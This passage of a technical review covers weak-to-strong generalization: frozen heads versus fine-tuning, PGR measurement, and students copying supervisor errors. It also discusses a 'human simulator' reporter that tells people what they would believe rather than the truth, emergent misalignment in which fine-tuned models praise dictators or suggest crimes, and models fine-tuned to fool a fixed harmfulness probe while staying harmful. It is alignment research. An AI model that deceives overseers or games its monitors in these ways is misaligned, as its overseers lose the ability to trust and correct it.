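Training only a head did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The other two were built to match the original data closely, so they had little shift. The advantage also depends on the quality of the pretrained features. With a worse pretraining method, fine-tuning could do better on shifted images too. On the bear dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of image by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts this larger movement for familiar images, though the difference is modest. Training the head before fine-tuning reduced both movements to about 0.001.

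All the labels in these experiments were correct, and the difficulty came from the inputs. Weak-to-strong experiments usually have wrong labels and test inputs much like the training inputs, so the middle column of the table is the relevant one for them. Fine-tuning does better there, as it did for Burns and colleagues. They also tried training the head first and got no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. That isn't too surprising, since the average benefit on familiar inputs was only 0.6 points even with correct labels. Their heads also started from the weights that the pretrained model used for writing "0" and "1", rather than from random weights as in the theorem.

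The last column could matter more in practice than in these experiments. If people can label only easy cases and then rely on the model for hard ones, the inputs shift and the labels are also unreliable. A frozen network might then do better than a fine-tuned one, so results from heads are not a safe lower limit on what fine-tuning achieves.

### Which ceiling to measure against

The gap between the 72% and 82% ceilings, which are averages that Burns and colleagues measured, also affects how to read PGR. As an invented example, suppose a supervisor scores 65%, a head trained on its labels scores 70%, and a fully fine-tuned student trained on the same labels scores 74%.

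| Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Head, 70% | Head on correct labels, 72% | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Head, 70% | Fine-tuning on correct labels, 82% | 5/17 = 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned, 74% | Fine-tuning on correct labels, 82% | 9/17 = 0.53 |

The head is four points less accurate than the fully trained network. It scores higher when each is measured against its own ceiling, 0.71 to 0.53, but lower when both are measured against the same ceiling. The head's own ceiling is the right one for measuring how much accuracy the head loses to wrong labels. Measuring how much of the model's ability weak supervision brings out requires the higher ceiling, 82%, because it is closer to what the model can do.

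A low ceiling also makes PGR unstable. If the supervisor's accuracy is 70% and the ceiling is 72%, one extra point of student accuracy adds 0.5 to the student's PGR, compared with about 0.08 if the ceiling is 82%. Accuracies are the safer measure here, as they are in comparisons with untrained networks.

Changing the ceiling is sometimes justified. When Burns and colleagues trained students on chat text before giving them weak labels, the extra step also improved models trained on correct labels. They gave the ceiling model the same step to keep this general improvement from inflating PGR, and PGR still rose by approximately 10–20%.

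The score used as the zero point of the PGR scale matters as much. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) had a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model label general-knowledge questions for a 13-billion-parameter one. The supervisor scored 43.1%, the student scored 74.7% after training on a random selection of its labels, and a student trained on correct labels scored 81.2%, which gives a PGR of 0.83. But the student had scored 73.8% before any training on the task, already a PGR of 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead use that earlier score as the zero point, and by their measure the weak labels provide only 12% of the improvement that correct labels do.

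This comparison is possible because a pretrained language model can answer multiple-choice questions unaided. A new head can't answer anything until it has been trained on labels, so frozen experiments have no equivalent way to separate what the student could already do from what the weak labels added.

### Open models

The closest thing to a comparison on identical weak labels comes from EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models. It repeated the experiment on 25 language datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It trained both models with LoRA, so their features could change. All the models were nearly perfect on four of the datasets, and the student beat its supervisor on the other 21.

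The researchers at EleutherAI then trained two simple classifiers on activations from layer 16 of 32 in the frozen student, using the same supervisor's predictions. One was a linear probe, and the other took a vote among the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. Each sometimes beat the LoRA student, but both did poorly on many datasets, and a few of their PGRs were so low that the researchers cut them off the chart. Middle layers seemed to work slightly better than early or late ones, so the poor results weren't specific to the last layer.

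The LoRA student also differed from the probe in using a version of the confidence loss by default. That loss had at most a small effect at this size, so it probably doesn't explain the difference in results. These results suggest that disappointing performance from a probe is little reason to expect the same from a fine-tuned student.

Whether a head labels tokens or documents can matter as much as whether the network is frozen. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 paper on removing unwanted material from training data, reports results for probes trained on labels from a weaker model. A probe that classified individual tokens (words or pieces of words) did better than the weak model, while a probe that classified whole documents did consistently worse than its weak counterpart. This may be because each document provides many token labels, whose errors average out,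 but only one document label.

The best recent results train the features but use frozen ones to check the labels.

| Experiment | Supervisor and student | What changed in the student | What frozen features did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B | Low-rank updates | Replaced the student, or filtered or rewrote its labels |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, general knowledge | Smallest model of the OLMo 2 or Qwen3 family, and students of up to 14 billion parameters | Low-rank updates | Judged which of the supervisor's labels to trust |
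| Wen and colleagues, method with PGR 0.93 | Qwen1.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B | Low-rank updates | Weighted the labels |
| Wen and colleagues, method with PGR 0.75 | The same | Fine-tuning | Chose half of the labels |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's last-layer features, whether the supervisor's answer is correct. They train it with correct labels from one general-knowledge test, then apply it to other tests and keep only the answers it rates most likely to be correct. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo student scored 80.9% when trained on those answers, compared with 74.7% for the random selection and 81.2% for correct labels. Of the eight students tested, five had results statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels, one did better and two did worse. The method needs correct labels for a similar task, so it requires more than the original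 experiment did.

In the method with a PGR of 0.93, one of Wen and colleagues' automated researchers searched without labels for a direction in the strong model's frozen features along which opposite answers get opposite scores. It then gave more weight to weak labels that agreed with this direction and trained low-rank updates on the reweighted labels. The method with a PGR of 0.75 kept weak labels that a probe could predict from the frozen features and that matched the labels of examples with similar features, among other criteria.

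EleutherAI had tried nearly the same thing, dropping the 10% of labels that differed most from its probes' predictions, and got worse results than from plain training. The models, datasets and share of labels dropped all differed, so it's hard to say why only one attempt succeeded. The automated researchers also had an advantage that wouldn't exist in practice, because they could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the PGR for each. This let them tune their methods to the test, and some tried many random seeds and kept the best. For the method that brought no significant gain on a production model, Wen and colleagues found that the base model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels.

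## Which of the supervisor's errors the student copies

Some of those methods used a strong model's frozen features to check weak labels. This helps only if the features match the truth where the supervisor is wrong, and they might match the supervisor's answers instead. A network trained on a great deal of human writing probably represents what people tend to believe as well as what is true, and training a head can select either. So even if that training only ever selects existing knowledge, it may select common beliefs rather than the truth.

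### Reporting the truth or simulating the supervisor

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans would look fine on camera only because someone had tampered with the camera. The predictor has to account for the tampering to get the picture right, so in some sense it knows about the tampering. To extract this knowledge, the developers add a second head, the *reporter*, which shares the predictor's internal computation. They train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" in cases simple enough for people to label.

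Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* expresses the predictor's model of the situation in human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, and in those cases people can't supply correct labels.

If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than an honest reporter does, because it reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues think training could tolerate a very low error rate. For example, if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be harmless. Weak labels are wrong far more often than that, 43% of the time in AlexNet's case.

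Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The first is that if the evaluator's training feedback contains learnable mistakes, every "robustly capable" agent simulates the evaluator and is dishonest. The second is that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce a simulator.

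The first theorem follows almost directly from its definitions. An agent is robustly capable if it gets the best possible score under every distribution of inputs, and when the supervisor assigns the scores, the highest-scoring answer is the supervisor's own. Real students fall well short of robust capability, which is why they can beat their supervisors. Training a head on a frozen network also favours whatever is easy to read from the features.

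Suppose a frozen network has two features, each equal to +1 or −1. Feature t is the true answer, and feature s is the network's prediction of the supervisor's label. The supervisor is right 80% of the time, "yes" and "no" are equally common, and s is equally likely to match the supervisor's label whether or not that label is right. If the head is trained with cross-entropy loss on unlimited weak labels, each feature's weight is the log odds that the feature matches the label.

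| How often s matches the weak label | Weight on t | Weight on s | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 1.10 | 100% |
| 85% | 1.39 | 1.73 | 71% |
| 95% | 1.39 | 2.94 | 77% |

When the two features disagree, the head follows the one that matches the labels more often, because that one has the larger weight. If the network predicts the supervisor less reliably than the supervisor predicts the truth, the student is always right. Once the network predicts the supervisor slightly more reliably than the supervisor predicts the truth, the student imitates the supervisor imperfectly and does worse than it, even though the features contain the true answer in every row.

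Burns and colleagues list this among the main ways their experiments differ from the problem they want to solve. Nobody pretrained their strong models to predict what small models would say, so the equivalent of s was probably weak. Future models are likely to be very good at predicting what people will say.

### Supervisors that a head can copy exactly

To test the effect directly, Burns and colleagues built supervisors whose errors the student could reproduce. They used a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family to compute frozen features for SciQ, a set of science questions. Each supervisor was a linear head trained on 10,000 correct labels using only the first k features. It then labelled the other 13,000 questions for the student, a linear head on all the features. The student could therefore copy its supervisor perfectly by giving the extra features a weight of zero.

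These students improved very little on their supervisors. On test questions they agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so they had learned its mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attributed to limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

They then replaced these labels with correct ones that they had flipped at random until the accuracy was the same as before. Now the student scored far above its labels. As described earlier, labels affect a head only through the sum of label × φ(x). If the labels are +1 and −1 and 30% of them are flipped at random, every entry of that sum shrinks to about 0.4 times its original size, plus some sampling noise. The ratios between the entries hardly change. For squared error, the head's weights shrink by the same factor, which leaves the sign of nearly every prediction as it was. (Burns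 and colleagues used logistic regression, for which this is only approximately true.)

The third version added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student reached roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

A student can therefore have a respectable PGR while copying every mistake in its supervisor's underlying rule. Suppose the rule is right 80% of the time, and one label in ten is then flipped at random. The labels are right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. A student that recovers the rule scores 80%. If the ceiling is 90%, its PGR is (80 − 74)/(90 − 74) = 0.375.

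This was one dataset and one model, and the supervisor's features were by design a subset of the student's, whereas a real supervisor also has features the student lacks. But the theory predicts this pattern. In the projection example, the student dropped only the error it had no feature for, and Xue and colleagues' operator P_s(I − P_w) makes a similar distinction when data are limited.

### Accuracy is a poor guide to which errors survive

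Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a head trained with squared error and unlimited weak labels:

student error = A + average of (Pe)²

Here A is the error of the best possible head, e is the supervisor's error on each input, and Pe is the part of e that the features can express. The rest of e has no effect on the student. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. A student trained on one set has an error of 3, while a student trained on the other has an error of 6, which is worse than its supervisors.

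The least accurate of several supervisors can be the best one to train the student on. If its errors are large but lie almost entirely outside what the student's features can represent, the student copies almost none of them. Weighting supervisors by their accuracy would give this one almost no weight, and Li and Cai prove that the student's avoidable error can then be any number of times larger than necessary.

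They also prove, by comparing two possible truths, that unlabelled data can't show whether a student has improved. Let u, z and v be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student's features are u and z, and the supervisor's labels are 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z.

| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 1 |
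| −0.5u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 1 |

Training on the weak labels did harm in the first row, where v was something the supervisor had got right and the student could not express, and helped in the second, where v was a mistake by the supervisor. The labels, the student and the misfit are identical in both rows, so telling the two cases apart requires correct labels, though Li and Cai show that a fairly small number can be enough.

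Systematic errors often come from a misleading clue, such as the background in the Waterbirds pictures. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies this case for linear students on fixed features. Suppose a supervisor learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which a few cows stand in deserts, then labels new photographs for the student. If these unusual pictures are equally common in both sets of photographs, the student beats its supervisor once it has enough weak labels. If their shares differ, the student may fail to beat it even with unlimited weak labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows.

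As a remedy, Liu and colleagues followed ordinary weak-to-strong training by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about. They used generalized cross-entropy, which tolerates wrong labels better than the usual loss. This consistently improved results on image datasets across ten supervisor-student pairs. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss in fine-tuning without selecting examples this way, and found no benefit. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than the loss, although the tasks and models also differed.

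### What fine-tuned students copy

The structure of the errors matters in fine-tuning as well. Starting from correct labels, Burns and colleagues flipped enough of them to match a real weak model's error rate, but chose which ones to flip in five different ways:

- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- where the strong ceiling model was most confidently right

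PGR varied greatly between these sets and the real weak labels, although all six were equally accurate. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training, whereas with errors from a real weak model, they often improved first and then began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students began copying them much sooner, presumably because length is easy to detect.

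In the experiments with real weak models, fine-tuned students' agreement with their supervisors was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 80%. Even if the student agrees on every question the supervisor got right, the other ten percentage points must come from the 30% it got wrong, so the student has copied at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

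When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy at predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer often peaked and then fell, well before it had gone through the data once. The student must have been learning the supervisor's errors as a pattern rather than memorizing particular wrong labels, because it had not yet seen any example twice. (Oh and colleagues' small networks also got worse with overtraining, though in their theory the cause is different.) On the language tasks, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, using correct labels to choose when to stop training gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than using weak labels. With the confidence loss, the benefit was only about 5 points, because that loss had already prevented much of the copying.

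Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even without early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least from limited data. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to human supervisors, whose mistakes are common in the pretraining text.

In a final experiment, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the weak label to every prompt, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". This reduced average PGR from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, with large differences between tasks.

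Freezing the network would probably not have helped here. The prompt is part of the input, so the network's features would very likely contain the stated label, just as they contain s in the earlier example. The stated label would match the weak labels every time, so training would favor a head that uses it.

### Using the labels to choose a concept

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning directly on weak labels is the wrong approach. In their main example, a weak model answers questions in the voice of a pirate, and the strong model should learn the voice. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model, Falcon-7B, answers in pirate style that it was John Wayne, when it was actually Paul Newman. A student trained on such answers learns both the voice and the false facts.

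Their theory treats the strong model as a mixture of concepts, which here are ways of answering. The weak labels come from the right concept, but with errors. Fine-tuning fits the labels while a penalty of strength η holds the student near the original model. If the weak labels are biased, the student's expected error is at least

(1/(1 + η))² × supervisor's squared bias + (η/(1 + η))² × original model's squared bias

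plus a third term that is never negative. With η = 0, the student has at least the supervisor's full squared bias. With a very large η, it hardly moves from the original model. With η = 1, it keeps at least a quarter of each. That can still be lower than the supervisor's error, so the result doesn't rule out a gain. It shows that no value of η removes the error completely, however many weak labels there are.

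This student is a linear model with no frozen features to restrict it. It can express everything in the supervisor's labels, like the SciQ students that could copy their supervisors exactly. Charikar and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion largely because they consider students that can't express some of the supervisor's errors.

Somerstep and colleagues propose using the weak labels only to indicate the concept:

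1. Put some weakly labelled examples in a prompt.
2. Have the original strong model answer new questions after reading them, with its weights unchanged.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on its own answers.

In step 2, the model picks up the pirate voice from the examples but takes the facts from its own knowledge, so it names Paul Newman. Under the theory's assumptions, the influence of wrong concepts falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. If the supervisor is worse, the model needs more examples to overcome that influence.

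The method was tested on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how GPT-4o-mini, after learning the pirate voice from Llama 2 7B, did on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. GPT-4o gave the scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's own answers, prompted with weak examples | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.79 | 8.42 |
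| Weak and strong answers mixed | 7.92 | 2.38 |

Bootstrapping passed on the style along with the errors. Somerstep and colleagues couldn't run the confidence loss without access to the model's weights, so they used a substitute, shown in the last row. It protected the content but taught little of the style.

On mathematics problems, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on weak labels often made it less accurate than it was before fine-tuning, while training it on its own prompted answers improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either method. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that a student trained on weak labels should have to beat both its supervisor and the strong model before fine-tuning. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' results with OLMo are consistent with this.

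The pirate task suits this method because style and accuracy are separate, so the prompt can convey one without the other. The theory assumes this separation by requiring that the supervisor's answers don't overlap with any of the strong model's wrong concepts. If one of those concepts were "what a person would believe", and the examples in the prompt fitted it better than they fitted the truth, the strong model would presumably go on to answer as a person would. This is the human simulator again, which the theorem excludes by assumption.

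### When another feature is more prominent than truth

One way to avoid copying a supervisor is not to use its labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use either no labels or correct labels only for a much easier task. All of the methods leave the network frozen. Some put examples in a prompt, and others train a linear probe on the features of Llama 3.1 8B or 70B.

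The best-known probing method, *contrast-consistent search*, gives the model each claim twice, once followed by "True" and once by "False". It then looks for a direction in the features along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. Truth has this property, but so does any other yes-or-no attribute of the claim. A simpler method takes the direction along which the difference between the two versions varies most across claims. The easy-to-hard probe is trained on correctly labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the direction it learns will represent truth in general.

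The first challenge added a distracting feature to the task of picking which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The prompt said that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation in one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense mostly by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent in the features.

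This resembles the prompt that Burns and colleagues used to state the weak label. Their labels rewarded the student for agreeing with the stated opinion, whereas here the methods tended to follow the opinion even though nothing rewarded agreement.

Naturally occurring distractions were worse. When the prompt asked whether each of a set of politicians' statements was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness. When the prompt asked about sexual content in comments from news sites, nearly every method's answers matched general toxicity about as well as sexual content, or better.

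The second challenge was imbalanced data, since anyone searching for rare misbehaviour will have mostly innocent examples. Each method had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen safe sequence ranks above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those examples. It scored 0.87 with the larger Llama but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

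Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On the mathematics problems, contrast-consistent search did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues had expected only the second result.

For the third challenge, they mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. A share of 50% means the method was about equally confident on both. No method reached 60%, although some scored above 0.8 at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In a summary of the work, Canavan and colleagues say that some probes had learned to tell mathematics from politics, while one prompting method marked all the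 politically liberal answers as correct.

A probe trained on correct labels, with a target halfway between true and false for the political claims, did well on this third task. The features evidently contained the information needed for the task, but the methods selected other information.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining up to 256 probes, hoping that at least some would track the truth, and using correct labels from the easy task to guide the search on the hard one. Combining probes built from the directions of greatest variation avoided the political distraction but did not solve the problem with news comments. Neither remedy was reliable on all three challenges. Christiano and colleagues had suggested combining reporters more cautiously, by treating a plan as suspect if any one of them reports tampering. Under that rule, a single reporter can flag a plan even when most of the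 others share the same mistake, though the rule would probably raise more false alarms.

Canavan and colleagues' results favor the unsupervised probes in one respect, because these methods find a direction but can't tell which end of it means "true", and the experimenters chose the end that scored better against correct answers. They didn't test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, so their results don't show what happens when weak labels guide the search for a direction or when the features can change.

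### What freezing prevents

Freezing the network protects a student from copying errors that no head can represent. Suppose a supervisor errs whenever a question is either long or negatively worded, but not both. If the features include one number for length and one for negation, a linear head can't reproduce this rule from them because the rule depends on a combination of the two. Full fine-tuning can build that combination in an earlier layer if the error recurs often enough. Oh and colleagues found that training can also help in this way, by building a detector for a true signal.

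A linear head is also too simple to simulate a person from scratch, so it can only use a prediction of the person's answer that is already easy to read from the network. Christiano and colleagues worry about larger reporters partly because these could learn to simulate people even if developers stopped them from using the predictor's model of human behaviour. But a linear head's simplicity can also keep it from learning to answer truthfully. Christiano and colleagues expect the hardest cases to be those in which a familiar human concept is a very complicated function of what the network represents. A linear head would fail to learn the direct translation in those cases, and might learn the human simulator instead if that happened to be simpler.

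There is good evidence that a head on frozen features inherits the part of its supervisor's systematic errors that it can express. Li and Cai prove this for squared error, and the SciQ experiment shows it on a real network. Their proof requires the trained student to be a linear function of its labels, so it does not extend to full fine-tuning, where the evidence is experimental. Only experiments with fine-tuned students have shown that larger models copy fewer of a real weak model's mistakes, or that stating the label in the prompt removes nearly all the gain.

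Neither set of results shows whether a fine-tuned student copies more errors than a head trained on the same labels. Comparing their accuracy isn't enough, because the fine-tuned student could be more accurate and still repeat more of its supervisor's errors. A direct test would be to train both kinds of student on one set of weak labels and count how many of the supervisor's errors each repeats on new questions. The test would be most informative with human labels, because a pretrained language model probably has good features for predicting them.

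## Which conclusions about alignment survive when the features change

Training a head on a frozen network gives developers a score but leaves the network unchanged. If the head learns from weak labels to recognise harmful replies, developers gain a detector, but the model is as likely to write a harmful reply as before. Training all the weights on the same labels can change what the model writes, even on subjects unrelated to the labels. So whether findings from frozen networks carry over depends partly on whether developers want to build a detector or change what the model writes.

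### When the head is the product

Some safety tools are heads on frozen networks, such as classifiers that use a chat model's activations to flag dangerous requests. Experiments on frozen networks match the setup of these tools until someone updates the underlying model and the head receives features unlike the ones it learned from.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured how much this matters for four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, Tsatsos trained a linear probe to tell 200 unsafe requests from 250 safe ones. Many of the safe requests used the same alarming words as the unsafe ones, such as asking how to kill (stop) a Python process. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of the base model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning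 the same base on 800,000 samples prepared with its R1 model.

The updates rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe requests by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed little. It started between 0.88 and 0.93, and the changes ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. On requests from other benchmarks, where the probes were initially less accurate, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

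A head's output changes only when the features move along its weight vector w. If the gap between two classes turns away from w by an angle θ, the part of the gap along w shrinks to cos θ of its former size, or 87% for a 30-degree turn. If each class's scores follow a bell curve, that loss would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, slightly more than this calculation predicts.

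The probes' ranking of requests carried over better than their threshold for flagging them. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Anyone who reuses a head after a model update should therefore recheck its threshold, even if its AUROC is unchanged.

How well a head works after the features change also depends on where in the text it reads them. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship on models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes that read the features at the text itself transferred with little loss, but probes at the position where the model forms its answer transferred less well. A head trained on weak labels would presumably transfer about as well as these probes did, and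 so would any errors it had copied from its supervisor.

### When the aim is to change the model

An experiment that keeps the network frozen can't show what else fine-tuning does to a model, and the side effects can be large. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the requests presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

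Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result by training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, although it gave the model only a score for each answer. Wang and colleagues list weak supervision among the ways this could happen in practice, since a supervisor who can't detect wrong answers may reward them.

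Weak labels are only partly wrong, so the results for mixed data are more relevant here. In Wang and colleagues' tests, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75%. Many weak supervisors are wrong at least 25% of the time.

Training on wrong answers can make a model misaligned even when the answers are harmless. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, used arithmetic problems, trivia, cooking questions and the rules of sports. They prompted a model for wrong answers, had it rewrite them to be more wrong, sorted the results into five levels, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level. In arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with mildly wrong training answers to over 60% with the most wrong ones. In all four subjects, the more strongly the original model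 disbelieved the training answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned copy was. The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers but still gave the right ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

The elicitation argument relies on the student knowing better than its labels, but in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments, wrong labels did the most damage when the student knew better. Unlike the training data in those experiments, weak labels are mostly right, are often just a yes or no, and are probably wrong mostly on hard questions, where the student's own beliefs are weaker. The results are a reason to look for side effects in weak-to-strong training, but they don't show how large those would be.

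Emergent misalignment is also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models seemed to recover almost immediately when trained on good answers, but that the apparent recovery was largely due to a difference in response length. In one of Nadaf's comparisons on a 14-billion-parameter model, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while the security-course version led to 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the original result. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1% with only 35 training steps on secure code. Developers who look for the problem may be able to fix it, but they wouldn't discover it by training heads.

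### The side effects draw on existing features

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's features into a large number of directions, many of which people can interpret. One direction that became more active after fine-tuning responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that fine-tuning had also weakened directions associated with giving helpful advice. Restoring just one of them brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model.

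Nadaf tested whether a structure of this kind exists before fine-tuning:

1. Have the original model read the same response twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that describes the speaker as careful. The response is identical, so the difference in its features reflects only who is supposed to be speaking.
2. Find the four main directions of this difference in each of four unrelated subjects. These sets of directions overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.
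3. Fine-tune the model on bad data while removing the shared directions from its activations throughout training.

Removing the shared directions reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, removing them also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. All the results come from a single model.

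If this is right, emergent misalignment is itself a case of elicitation. The model already represented reckless characters, so the training data didn't have to teach it how they talk, and fine-tuning made it act like one. It is therefore not very reassuring that fine-tuning only brings out what a model already contains.

Frozen features may also help researchers predict where fine-tuning will cause side effects, even though training only a head doesn't cause any. Nadaf found the directions in a network that had not yet been fine-tuned on bad data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

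### Training a model to score well on a head

Burns and colleagues judged their reward models only by accuracy. They did not test whether a reward model trained on weak labels would still work in the next step, reinforcement learning, in which developers train a chat model to score well on it. A head can be accurate on ordinary replies but fail on the unusual ones that this training favours.

A linear head's scores are especially easy to distort if training can change the features it reads. Suppose a head gives a harmful reply a score of 3, and training pushes the score towards −1. If the head's weight vector w has a length of 2, moving the features a distance of (3 + 1)/2 = 2 in the direction opposite to w lowers the score to −1. The features can stay the same in every direction perpendicular to w, including any that lead the model to write the harmful reply.

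In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers took models that comply with harmful requests and fine-tuned them to get low scores from a harmfulness probe, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. When they kept the probe fixed, its loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially. In a second experiment with updated probes, a model's honesty score under pressure to lie rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several. Probes trained from scratch afterwards could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before.

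Even with updated probes, the models trained on harmfulness almost never refused a request openly, and many of their replies were garbled. The updates also relied on 1,500 examples that already had harmfulness labels. If those labels came from a weak supervisor, updating could correct for features that had moved, but not for the supervisor's mistakes.

A separate reward model that reads only the finished text is harder to fool in this way, because the chat model can't directly change the reward model's features. Even so, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can give worse results in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. But a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal in *best-of-N* sampling, where an unchanged model writes N replies and the reward model picks one. PGR is usually calculated from accuracy, so it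 is a better guide to how well a head will choose among replies than to how well it will train a model.

The probes in these experiments didn't learn from a weaker model's labels, so the results don't directly answer Burns and colleagues' question. But they make it unsafe to assume that a reward head with a high PGR will stay reliable under reinforcement learning.

### Students can beat their supervisors

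Of the common conclusions from frozen networks, the one with the best support under full fine-tuning is that students can outperform their weak supervisors. For this to happen, pretraining has to favour the truth over the supervisor's errors, and training has to stop before the student copies too many of them. Burns and colleagues fully fine-tuned students whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, and performance gap recovered (PGR) was positive in virtually every setting. Students can also beat their supervisors without fine-tuning. When the researchers put weakly labelled examples in a prompt, the largest models did at least as well as they did after ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels.

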